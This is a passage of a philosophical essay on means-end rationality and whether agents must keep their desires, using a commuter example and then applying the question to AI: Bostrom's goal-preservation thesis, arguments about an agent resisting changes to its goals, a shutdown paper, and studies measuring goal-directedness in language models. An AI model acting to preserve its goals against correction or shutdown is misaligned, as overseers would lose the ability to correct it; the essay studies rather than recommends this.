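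A philosopher can avoid concluding that either man has a reason by treating the rule as a standard internal to intentional action. Many activities have such standards. A poisoner who gets the dose wrong has poisoned badly, though nobody thinks he had a reason to do it better. Similarly, taking the means one believes necessary may be part of exercising agency well. On this view, Raskolnikov exercises agency badly if he keeps his plan but doesn't sew the loop, and it doesn't follow that he has any reason to sew it.

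This seems to fit most naturally with what interpretability can establish, because the neighbour was already judging how well Mara's conduct fits together. It also deals with the single Monday, since one wrong note is a fault in a performance even when everyone can still recognise the sonata. But it doesn't give Mara a reason to exercise her agency well that morning. If she has one, it comes from whatever makes being at work worthwhile for her.

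### Whether coherence matters in itself

If Raskolnikov sewed the loop, he would become more coherent, but this would make nothing better. Cases like this lead Niko Kolodny and Raz to doubt that coherence matters in itself. Kolodny thinks it seems to matter because of what the agent already believes. Mara presumably thinks that she has good reason to be at work by nine, and she knows that the train is the only way to get there on time. So she already thinks that she has reason to catch it, and when we tell her that she ought to, we are pointing this out. Raz explains similarly why people suppose that ends give reasons. Someone who adopts a goal normally believes that it is worth pursuing, and therefore believes that there is reason to take the means, which is false if the goal is worthless.

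Wallace's teacher is a good test of this explanation. He doesn't think he has any reason to go to the beach. Suppose he skips his class, still intends to go to the beach, and then can't be bothered to catch the only bus. Anyone who thinks missing the class is his only fault can side with Kolodny, but anyone who sees a second fault in not catching the bus needs a requirement of coherence to explain it, because the teacher believes he has no reason to catch the bus.

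Raz holds that there is no special principle about means and ends for people to violate. When failing to take the means is irrational, the fault lies in the person's general capacity to respond to reasons. He also thinks that people often have an end, and no intention about the means, without being irrational. In one of his examples, he has two hours to spare before visiting a friend in Covent Garden and hasn't decided between the bus, the underground, a taxi and walking. In another, a smoker intends to give up and is convinced that the only way is to stop altogether, but hasn't yet formed the intention to do that because he is still working up his nerve. These cases refute a crude version of the coherence requirement but not the careful one, which applies only to someone who believes that he must form the intention *now*, and the smoker doesn't believe that.

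Sylvan's proposal in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* is more radical about means and less radical about coherence. Sylvan accepts that practical rationality has its own structure, which we can't reduce to what people think they have reason to do, but denies that this structure consists of means and ends. Suppose you want to respect a friend's privacy, so you knock and wait before going into her room. Knocking is what respecting her privacy amounts to on this occasion, and it would be odd to describe it as a means of producing a state of affairs in which someone respects her privacy. Someone who wants a light vegetarian lunch and settles on the salad also goes from a general intention to a specific one without choosing a means, since she may want to eat the salad for its own sake. Sylvan would explain why such choices are rational by appealing to what people value and what they do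 for the sake of it.

That describes the knock and the salad well. Mara's train fits less well, because she doesn't value the journey and would skip it if she could wake up at her desk. Sylvan can say that she catches it for the sake of something she does value, perhaps doing her job properly, and that this relation explains why the intention is rational. But the neighbour would still need to know that the train gets her to work and the bus doesn't, which is what made the train a means. The change wouldn't help with bad ends either, because the structure Sylvan describes depends on what the agent values, and a murderer can act for the sake of values as repellent as his plans.

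## Handling changes of desire

Every verdict on Mara's Monday so far depends on her still wanting to be at work by nine. If she had stopped wanting that on Sunday night, she would have broken no rule about means and ends by staying on the sofa. The derivation does not rule out this excuse, even though it relies on stable desires from its first premise onwards. An interpreter can assume that an agent's desires stay the same without the agent being required to keep them the same.

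### Why the assumption isn't a requirement

To learn anything from a year of mornings, the neighbour has to assume that Mara wanted much the same things all year. If she didn't, the neighbour's account of her will be poor, but it doesn't follow that Mara has failed at anything. Similarly, a sitter who moves during a long exposure blurs the photograph, but he has done nothing wrong unless he had agreed to sit still.

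The derivation uses stability only as a condition. Anyone who stably desires E has a reason to take the means, and omitting a necessary means *while keeping the desire* doesn't make sense. Neither claim implies that anyone ought to keep the desire. That conclusion would need a further argument that people ought to be interpretable, that they can be interpretable only if their desires are stable, and that they therefore ought to keep their desires stable. This argument starts from an "ought" that the derivation was supposed to explain. It also assumes that if people ought to do something, they ought to take the necessary means to it, a principle with well-known counterexamples. Even if we grant all of this, interpretability only requires most desires to last for a while, so it doesn't require Mara to keep this one past Sunday.

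Interpreters can also handle a change of desire once they know about it. If Mara has a baby in June and moves to the afternoon shift, the neighbour can treat the mornings before and after June as two periods and assume that her desires are stable within each.

### The timing argument

Much of the recent debate about whether a rational agent will keep its goals concerns advanced AI. In his instrumental convergence thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means are useful for almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent agent would probably pursue them whatever it wanted. One of the means he lists is preserving one's own goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument for this. An agent that cares only about maximising some quantity will never choose an action that it can predict would change what it maximises, because it would then stop maximising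 that quantity.

An agent's present goal can sometimes give it reason to abandon that goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine that wants only paperclips and considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It has to ask which choice would lead to more paperclips, and normally the answer is to keep its goal. But suppose a more powerful machine kidnaps it and orders it to switch. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, its present goal gives it reason to obey.

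Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, make a different objection. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that an agent who drops the goal is thereby irrational. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Since Bostrom's thesis is supposed to apply to agents with any goals whatever, they think its supporters can rely only on means-rationality. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

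1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has.
2. While the agent still has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it.
3. Once the agent has dropped the goal, means-rationality no longer requires any means to it.
4. So there is no time at which the agent, by dropping the goal, fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
5. So means-rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals.

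In one of Southan and colleagues' examples, simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and on the second day no longer cares about the wall. According to them, she is not irrational on either day.

The obvious reply, which they call the delay objection, is that Marian failed to take a necessary means on the first day, when she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it wouldn't be unless she pressed the button. They answer that an agent normally mustn't ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal, but that this doesn't apply when the missing means is the goal itself. By the time the wall is left half painted, painting it is no longer Marian's goal, so she never fails to achieve a goal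 that she has at the time.

This answer confuses failing to achieve an end with failing to take the means to it. When Mara sat in the tunnel until ten, she failed to achieve her end but had done nothing irrational. If she had stayed on the sofa and a colleague had happened to drive past and picked her up, she would have achieved her end despite having been incoherent at 6:55. The coherence requirement concerns what an agent intends and believes at one time. On the first day, Marian intends that the wall be blue, believes that this now depends on her intending to press the button, and doesn't intend to press it. This makes her incoherent, whatever she wants on the second day.

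The answer works better for some desires than for others. A thirsty man normally wants water only while he is thirsty, so he would lose nothing by taking a pill that removed his thirst. Parfit called desires like this conditional on their own persistence. If Marian wanted the wall blue only while she liked blue, she could let the goal lapse without neglecting it. But if she is painting the wall for her daughter, she wants it to be blue whether or not she still cares tomorrow.

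Another objection is that having a goal already involves being disposed to protect it. On the definition of desire used so far, Mara is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her to work by nine, which may include protecting the desire. Southan defines a goal more thinly, as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and sees no reason why an agent must also care about keeping every such end. Southan is right that the agent needs no separate concern for keeping it, since a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to lose the craving. But if an agent knows that keeping a goal would help to achieve it, and this knowledge does not tend to move the agent at all, it is hard to see in what sense the agent has the goal.

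Humans may also have reasons of well-being to keep a goal, for example if giving it up would make them miserable. The timing argument excludes these reasons because it is supposed to apply even to agents that have no well-being.

### A pill that removes a desire

On Sunday evening, someone offers Mara a pill that will remove her desire to be at work by nine while she sleeps. By her present desires, being there is worth 10. She thinks she will get there with probability 0.9 if she keeps the desire, and with probability 0.1 if she takes the pill, since a friend may drag her along anyway. By the desires she has as she decides, the two options are worth

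$$0.9\times 10=9 \quad\text{(refuse)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times 10=1 \quad\text{(take the pill)}.$$

If the pill would change nothing else she cares about, taking it is as poor a choice as walking away from the station. She still has the desire when she takes it. Her indifference on Monday doesn't make the choice any better, just as falling asleep at the wheel doesn't excuse a driver who took a sleeping tablet before setting off.

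The pill might still be worth taking for other reasons. By the corrected condition from the derivation, refusing it fits her desires better only if $(0.9-0.1)\times 10 = 8$ exceeds the value of everything she would give up by refusing. If punctuality is ruining her health, she may gain more than 8 by no longer caring about it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together.

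A desire that simply fades is different. If Mara goes to bed wanting to be at work and wakes up not caring, she has never chosen an option worth 1 over an option worth 9. Southan and colleagues' conclusion is correct here. Marian's case lies in between, because her goal fades by itself but she could have prevented this.

| How the desire goes | Choice made while she has the desire | Verdict by that desire |
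|---|---|---|
| She takes the pill | An option worth 1 instead of one worth 9 | Worse by 8 |
| She foresees the fading and could stop it, but doesn't | The same, less the cost of stopping it | Worse if stopping it costs less than 8 |
| It fades and she didn't foresee it | None | Nothing to assess |

Southan and colleagues intend their argument to cover deliberate changes of goal, which include taking the pill. They get the result they want if the means-end rule covers only *necessary* means. Mara still has a one-in-ten chance of getting to work after taking the pill, so keeping the desire isn't strictly necessary for her end, and she doesn't break the rule by taking the pill. But this has nothing to do with timing, and it wouldn't help if the pill reduced her chance to zero. Their own definition of means-rationality also refers to *suitable* means, and a plan that cuts the chance of success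 from 90 per cent to 10 per cent is hardly suitable.

The wide version of the rule seems to offer another defence. It lets Mara comply by giving up the end, and the pill makes her give it up. Whether this works depends on when she gives it up. Let $E_{\text{Sun}}$ stand for "Mara has the end on Sunday evening" and $M_{\text{Sun}}$ for "she refuses the pill". In the case where the pill leaves her no chance, the wide version requires

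$$O(\neg E_{\text{Sun}} \lor M_{\text{Sun}}).$$

She takes the pill while she still has the end, so neither part is true and she breaks the rule. If she had just decided on Sunday that punctuality wasn't worth the trouble, $E_{\text{Sun}}$ would have been false from that moment, and she would have complied. The timing argument is therefore right about changing one's mind, which the wide version freely allows, but wrong about the pill, because the wide version doesn't allow people to arrange for their minds to be changed later while they still hold the end.

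So the rule sometimes gives people a reason to protect a desire, but this reason comes from the desire and disappears when the desire does. It isn't a general requirement to keep one's desires stable.

### Gallow's random desires

A different way to approach the question is to ask how often an agent's desires would favour keeping them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by a function $D$ that gives each way the world might be a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies her. He then treats her desires as a random draw from all such functions, under three assumptions:

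- We expect every world to satisfy her equally well.
- Our uncertainty about each world is symmetrical around that expected value.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

He also assumes that she maximises expected value, judged by the desires she has when she chooses.

In Gallow's example, Sia will choose between two prizes, $a$ and $b$. She may first change her desires, in which case she will certainly choose $a$. If she keeps them, she will choose whichever prize she now prefers. She may also care about whether her desires change, so "keeps her desires and gets $a$" and "changes them and gets $a$" count as different worlds. With $k$ for keeping and $c$ for changing, she keeps her desires if

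$$\max\{D(W_{ka}),\,D(W_{kb})\} > D(W_{ca}).$$

Each world on the left has an even chance of ranking above the one on the right, and she keeps her desires if at least one of them does. So she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep them.

If all three values also come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, and Sia keeps her desires two times in three. If there were ten prizes and changing her desires would still commit her to $a$, she would keep them ten times in eleven. The assumption that the values are independent is odd, since someone who likes $a$ will probably like it whether or not her desires change. But dropping it needn't weaken the result. If Sia cares almost entirely about the prize, and only minor considerations decide between keeping and changing her desires when the prize is the same, she keeps them about three times in four.

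The result holds for decisions of this shape but not for all decisions. Gallow gives an example in which Sia repeatedly chooses between two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left one. She could keep her present goal by never pressing the left button, but then she would never achieve it. Pressing the left button at once serves her present goal best, even though it changes that goal, because her desires will then alternate and she will press the left button five times in ten presses.

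Gallow doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so he can't say how often keeping one's desires is the better choice overall. He thinks the same mechanism will operate in many other decisions, and calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But he points out that an agent can be *more* likely to do something without being likely to do it, and concludes that the biases he finds give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. He also grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires would be random, though training a system for a task might well make it more likely to want to do that task.

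This result concerns what a maximiser would do, so it can't show that agents ought to keep their desires. In the minority of cases where Sia's desires favour a change, she would be irrational to refuse it. Her bias also comes from the ordinary rule of choosing what one now wants most, applied to a choice that affects later choices, so explaining it doesn't require an added requirement of stability.

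### Plans, long actions and later values

Michael Bratman thinks agents like us face a further demand, but it applies to plans rather than desires. We can't work everything out at the moment of action, and we need to coordinate with other people and with our own later selves. So we settle some things in advance, which helps only if we don't reconsider them whenever something more attractive comes along. In one of his examples, a pianist who performs every evening dines beforehand with a friend who offers him good wine. He knows drinking spoils his playing and has decided not to drink. When the bottle arrives, he would rather drink tonight and abstain on other nights, and he will feel the same way every night.

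Bratman suggests that it is normally rational to stick to a plan if you would later be glad that you had, and would regret it if you hadn't. The pianist would be glad after the performance. Someone who stuck to a plan to drink Kavka's toxin would not be glad the next day, since she would be ill for nothing. By this test, Mara should catch the train if, by evening, she would be glad she had gone to work, even if she would rather stay in bed at 6:55.

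This is sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from interpretability. If Mara's desires really have changed by 6:55, the standard they set has changed too, and the derivation supports staying in bed. Someone who bases reasons on present desires would have to explain why Mara should care how she will feel in the evening. If she already cares, her present desires include that concern, and we don't need a separate rule about plans.

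In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Sergio Tenenbaum starts from actions that take time, such as baking a cake. Baking is a "gappy" action, because the baker also does things in the meantime that aren't means to the cake. Answering the phone for five minutes does no harm, and neither does another five minutes, but someone who does this often enough will never have a cake. Tenenbaum concludes that whether an agent was rational over a stretch of time isn't determined by whether the agent was rational at each moment.

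If Tenenbaum is right, the timing argument has a gap. Southan and colleagues infer that there is no failure at all because there is no failure at any one time, and the baker example shows that this doesn't follow. But Tenenbaum's principle doesn't help someone who wants to require stable ends. It concerns what people must do while they are pursuing an end, and someone who gives up on the cake is no longer pursuing that end.

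Brunero again considers this starting point too narrow. Suppose a woman intends to swim in a race tomorrow and believes that to do so she must intend to register online, but doesn't intend to register. She seems irrational already, before she has done anything that we could assess as an extended action. Tenenbaum could say that she has begun to pursue the race just by intending to swim in it, but that greatly stretches the idea of action. In *Rational Powers and Inaction*, Sarah Paul raises a related worry that the theory requires too little progress. It can be true that someone is getting in shape even if she never ends up in shape, so a person might count as exercising her powers of instrumental rationality while making no progress. This makes long projects hard for the neighbour to interpret. If Mara has opened her Portuguese textbook twice since March, it may be impossible to say whether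 she is learning the language slowly or has given up.

Duncan MacIntosh discusses conflicts between what people value now and what they will value later. He asks whether it can be rational to acquire new wants to get what one presently wants, as Sia does with the buttons. He argues that rational choice aims at eventually getting what one *now* wants, even if one will no longer want it then, and not at a state in which the want and its object exist together. This is his reply to the worry that it is pointless to bring something about if one won't want it by the time it arrives.

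On this view, Mara should refuse the pill and Sia should press the button. The view also answers the delay reply, since it doesn't matter whether the blue wall is still Marian's goal when the paint dries. The drawback is that people have no reason to serve wants they merely expect to have. A twenty-year-old who doesn't care about being comfortable at seventy would have no reason to save for it, however sure she was that she would care later. Many people will think she is making a mistake by not saving, but to criticise her we would need a requirement of concern for one's own future, which is different both from the means-end rule and from a requirement to keep one's desires the same.

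### How much change an agent can undergo

Since agents may change their desires, the remaining problem is how often they can do so before an observer can no longer interpret them. Suppose that on each of ten mornings Mara catches the train if she wants to be at work and stays at home if she doesn't. If the neighbour allows her desire to switch on or off at most $k$ times, the number of the 1,024 possible records that fit exactly is

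$$2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{9}{i}.$$

| Changes allowed | Records that fit | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 92 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 260 | 25.4% |
| 4 | 512 | 50.0% |
| 9 | 1,024 | 100% |

If the neighbour allows one change of desire, they can still rule out 98 per cent of records. With four changes they can rule out only half, and with nine, one for every night, none. Each extra change makes a successful interpretation less informative, though no line in the table marks the point where interpretability ends.

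The count treats every change of desire as unpredictable. If the neighbour can predict when the changes will come, allowing them doesn't increase the number of records that fit. Sia's desires reverse with every press, yet once we know how the buttons work, only two records of ten presses fit her, one for each goal she might start with. That is the same number as if her desires never changed. Similarly, a new baby explains why Mara stopped catching the train in June, and the neighbour could have predicted the change.

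We can also recognize a change of desire only if other things about the person stay the same. When Mara moves to the afternoon shift, she still speaks the same language, remembers the same people and believes most of what she believed in May. If all of this changed overnight, the neighbour would have no grounds for saying that the same woman had changed her mind rather than that somebody new was living in the house. Small changes don't raise this doubt, and most of us make them all the time if, as the research that Kim discusses suggests, people construct many of their preferences on the spot.

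Parfit describes a harder case. A young Russian nobleman, who will inherit large estates, intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he expects to lose his ideals, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to in middle age. He tells her that if he loses these ideals, she should think of the older man as somebody else. An interpreter can still treat the two as one person. The older man's conduct makes sense if he remembers signing the document and now regrets it, and we can't describe that regret without treating him as the person who signed. But no single set of desires explains both the signing and the begging, so the interpreter has to divide his life into periods, as the neighbour did with Mara's year.

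How long those periods must be depends on the ends. Marian needs two days to paint the wall, so an interpreter can attribute that end to her only if it could last for two days. Mara's end has to last from Sunday evening until nine on Monday. If an agent's desires never lasted longer than a minute, an observer might still interpret the agent minute by minute, but the agent could carry out an hour-long plan only if its successive desires happened to fit together.

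## Testing whether an AI system acts on stable goals

Researchers can put an AI system in the same situation hundreds of times, change one detail and record what it does. Mara's neighbour sees each of her mornings only once, and can't rerun Monday to find out what she would have done if the railway had cancelled the 7:10. But researchers can still invent a goal to fit whatever the system did, just as the neighbour could invent a new desire for Mara every minute.

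A system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it pursues some goal. Computer scientists have built tests for this on Dennett's intentional stance. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the goals that the system might be pursuing.
2. Record what it does.
3. For each goal, build a model of an agent that pursues it and sometimes makes mistakes, and see how well the model predicts the record.
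4. Compare this with a description that doesn't mention a goal.
5. Change the setting and check whether the same goal still predicts what the system does.

The comparison in step 4 is necessary because almost any behaviour fits some goal, and a simple reflex may fit the behaviour better. Changing the setting helps separate the system's goal from things that usually occur with it.

### Agents and devices

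Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device reacts to its input, while an agent chooses the actions that best serve a goal. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to predict as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would be an enormous list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, since both descriptions are about equally simple.

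Orseau and colleagues give each kind of description a probability of one half to begin with. Let $M_g$ be the probability of the recorded actions if the system is an agent, averaged over the candidate goals, and $M_d$ their probability if it is a device, averaged over the possible devices. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each candidate device's next move depended on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction, and a number lower by 1 means the record is about 2.7 times as probable.

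| What the triangle did | As a device ($-\ln M_d$) | As an agent ($-\ln M_g$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned towards another | 64.5 | 92.1, or 30.3 if its goal may change |

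The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed still counts as an agent, because a device would have been very unlikely to reach the goal. The random triangle is judged to be a device with 92 per cent probability, but only because the observer had to choose between two bad descriptions. When the triangle followed walls, the device description was much more probable, partly because "avoid walls" wasn't among the candidate goals.

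In the last row, the triangle that changed direction looks like a device if the observer assumes its goal is stable, but like an agent by a huge margin if the goal may change. In Orseau and colleagues' model, the probability that the goal changes at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, so every change makes the record less probable, and a triangle that kept changing its goal would stop looking like an agent. The neighbour could likewise decide in advance how unlikely each overnight change in Mara's desires is, instead of forbidding such changes or allowing any number of them.

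Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how a pattern of behaviour might have arisen. Someone could generate behaviour by picking an action at random for every situation. Or they could pick a reward function at random and then work out behaviour that earns nearly as much reward as possible. The score is the ratio

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{nearly optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random actions})},$$

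where $\pi$ is the behaviour. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate this ratio. In small artificial environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the behaviour kept returning to the state it was already in, which goal-directed behaviour did less often.

They also fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a short piece of text), and others on a single random token, to imitate a rare reward. A classifier could use the copies' internal activity to tell the two groups apart, even after fine-tuning on a different set of problems. This suggests that the kind of feedback changes a model's internal activity, but it doesn't show that a model given rare feedback pursues a goal.

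### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues' agents are as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a harmless one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a model of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the amount by which a goal predicts a system's actions better than chance does. For a system that makes a series of decisions, with $n_t$ options at decision $t$, it comes to

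$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's behaviour, $U$ is a utility function representing the goal, and $a_t$ is the action the system takes in situation $s_t$. The model agent $\pi_\beta$ pursues $U$ with reliability $\beta$, as in the formula for Mara's choice between the train and the sofa. Of all agents with the same average success, it behaves the most randomly, which keeps assumptions beyond the goal to a minimum. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes an average over what the system actually does.

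Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, that there is cheese on one side, and that it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the model agent goes towards the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}},$$

which equals 0.8 when $\beta=\ln 2$. Chance would give 0.5, so the score is

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.54-0.26=0.28\text{ bits}.$$

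MacDermott and colleagues report 0.19 for the same mouse because they use natural logarithms. Dividing the more precise figure, 0.193, by $\ln 2$ gives 0.28 bits again. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score per decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 20% | 0.28 bits |

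The score measures evidence. Mara took the train on nine days out of ten, which gives 0.53 bits a day, or 5.3 bits in total. Since $2^{5.3}$ is about 40, her record is about 40 times as probable if she wants to be at work as it is if she tosses a coin, which matches the neighbour's earlier calculation.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets the same score as one that seeks it just as often, because the formula allows $\beta$ to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the first mouse could be given a negative score instead. Anyone interested in the means-end rule has to make this change, because otherwise Armstrong and Mindermann's reverse planner would score as highly goal-directed.

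To find the best value of $\beta$, the algorithm starts with a guess and works backwards from the last decision to calculate how good each action is. It needs a value for every situation that an action might lead to, and uses

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$. When $\beta$ is large and positive, this is close to the value of the best action. The algorithm then compares how much utility the model agent and the real system obtain on average. If the real system does better, the algorithm raises $\beta$, and if it does worse, it lowers $\beta$. In the mouse's case, a model with $\beta=0$ obtains 0 on average, while the mouse obtains $0.8-0.2=0.6$. So $\beta$ goes up until the model also obtains 0.6, which happens at $\ln 2$.

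If nobody knows what the goal might be, the algorithm can search for one by also adjusting the utility function. The search may not find the best one, so its score is only a lower bound.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must cross from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When only one square counted as the goal, the best possible behaviour scored 37.8 (in natural logarithms) for that goal. When three squares counted, the score fell to 16.8, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when the algorithm searched for a goal itself, the score stayed between 32 and 36 however many squares counted. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one it was optimising predicted its behaviour better.

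When the agent was made to choose one move in ten at random, it scored only 2.4 for the goal it had, but 26.1 for the best goal the search could find. This is probably because agents in the model are especially careful beside a cliff, while this one moved at random there as often as anywhere else. An observer who is wrong about the kind of mistakes a system makes can therefore attribute the wrong goal to it.

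The score also compares a goal only with chance, so a mouse that turned towards the smell of cheese by reflex would score the full 1 bit. Orseau and colleagues' method is better in this respect because it includes reflex as a possible explanation.

A theorem in the same paper shows that if Mara's actions affect whether she gets to work by nine only by affecting whether she catches the 7:10, then her score for being on the train is at least as high as her score for being at work. MacDermott and colleagues call being on the train a pseudo-terminal goal, because from her conduct it looks just like something she wants for its own sake. The derivation requires knowing which of the two she wants for its own sake, since otherwise it could give her a reason to board a train that no longer goes to work. The neighbour can find out only by seeing what she does in a changed setting, such as when the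 7:10 stops halfway.

### Whether the measure is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their arguments concern odd cases, such as a maze with no cheese, where a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders about. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their goal-directedness score is zero whenever a system can't affect the goal, so the wandering mouse doesn't count as pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show whether the mouse wants cheese. That is true, but we can test whether it does by putting cheese in the maze.

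A more serious difficulty is how precisely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. An experimenter can rule out "something yellow" by offering the mouse a yellow sponge, but other descriptions will always fit the results equally well. The problem also arises in practice, as in CliffWorld, where the search found a narrower goal than the right one.

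Such tests also have practical limits when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable, which is a problem because many AI systems will have to deal with people and other AI systems.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits a particular model, rather than a property of the system itself. But they accept that such scores can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear and use them in suitable settings. A defender of the measure can reply that it already makes its assumptions clear, because the utility function is part of the formula. Researchers who agree on the goal, the options and the setting will get the same score. On this view, the score is relative to those choices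 without being subjective, just as a car's speed is relative to a frame of reference.

This is a good reply to the charge that the scores are arbitrary. However, we can't convert a score for "cheese" into a score for "something yellow" the way we can convert a car's speed relative to the road into its speed relative to a passing train. Predicting a mouse in an ordinary maze may not require choosing between these goals, but the derivation does, because the mouse has a reason to approach the yellow sponge only if we describe its goal as "something yellow".

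### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, changed the setting more than the earlier studies did. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, on mazes written out as text. They prompted it to reach a goal square one move at a time and always showed it the whole maze. The model attempted each maze ten times, across 300 mazes that varied in size and number of walls.

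The model chose the best move less often in larger mazes and in those with more walls. It may have been less able to find the way in these mazes, so the result doesn't show that it pursued the goal less firmly. Arghal and colleagues therefore also changed the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them, and swapping the start with the goal. They found no statistically significant difference in how well the model did. So "reach the goal square" predicts its behaviour better than a habit such as "go up and to the right".

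Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) separate ability from goal-directedness more directly. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method as estimating what a model can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best that a model with those abilities could achieve. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's team found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably different from performance and carries over from one task to another. Applying the means-end rule requires the same distinction, since a person who can't read a timetable may miss a train without breaking the rule.

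Arghal and colleagues then added keys to some of the mazes.

| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way to the goal, and the key opens it | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two paths are equally short, and one has a useless key on it | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

The first row is a clear case of taking a necessary means, because the model needed the key and fetched it every time. But it also sometimes fetched a useless key, and when there was no door, 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. An association between keys and success, learned in training, seems the more likely explanation, though an interpreter could also say that the model has a weak desire for keys. A maze where fetching a useless key took many extra steps could test between the two explanations,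 because a weak desire for keys should then give way to the stronger desire.

The researchers also looked for the model's beliefs in its internal activity. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on that activity and recovered a rough map of the maze that included the model's own position and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the map. The map could help with the neighbour's problem of having to work out both beliefs and desires from the same conduct. If it puts the goal in the wrong place, a wrong move may just result from a false belief. If the map is right and the model still moves away from the goal, the move looks more like a lapse.

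The model pursued a goal in many mazes, but the researchers had put that goal in the prompt, so these results don't show that the model has goals of its own that last from one conversation to the next.

### Choices that fit one ranking

Researchers can test whether a language model has preferences of its own by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes and checking whether its choices fit one ranking. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and reported that larger models had more coherent preferences. Such results need careful checking, because a model's answers may depend on how the researcher asks the questions.

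Suppose a model always chooses the option listed first. If the researcher lists every pair in alphabetical order, the model's choices among five drinks will perfectly fit a single ranking, the alphabetical one. Coin tosses would produce choices that fit a single ranking less than one time in eight. If the researcher asks about each pair in both orders, the model's two answers will conflict every time. Averaging the two answers will make the model seem indifferent between all five drinks, which is also perfectly consistent. A good fit therefore means little unless we also know how often reversing the order changed the model's answer.

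Changes in wording are harder to interpret, as they were in the experiments on people. If a model chooses tea over coffee in one conversation and coffee over tea in another, its preference may have changed. But the second prompt may also have led it to believe something different about the drinks, or to play the part of someone who likes coffee. To avoid explaining away every such difference, researchers have to decide beforehand which prompts describe the same choice, and then count any difference between the answers to those prompts as evidence against a single stable ranking.

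### Attributing desires to a language model

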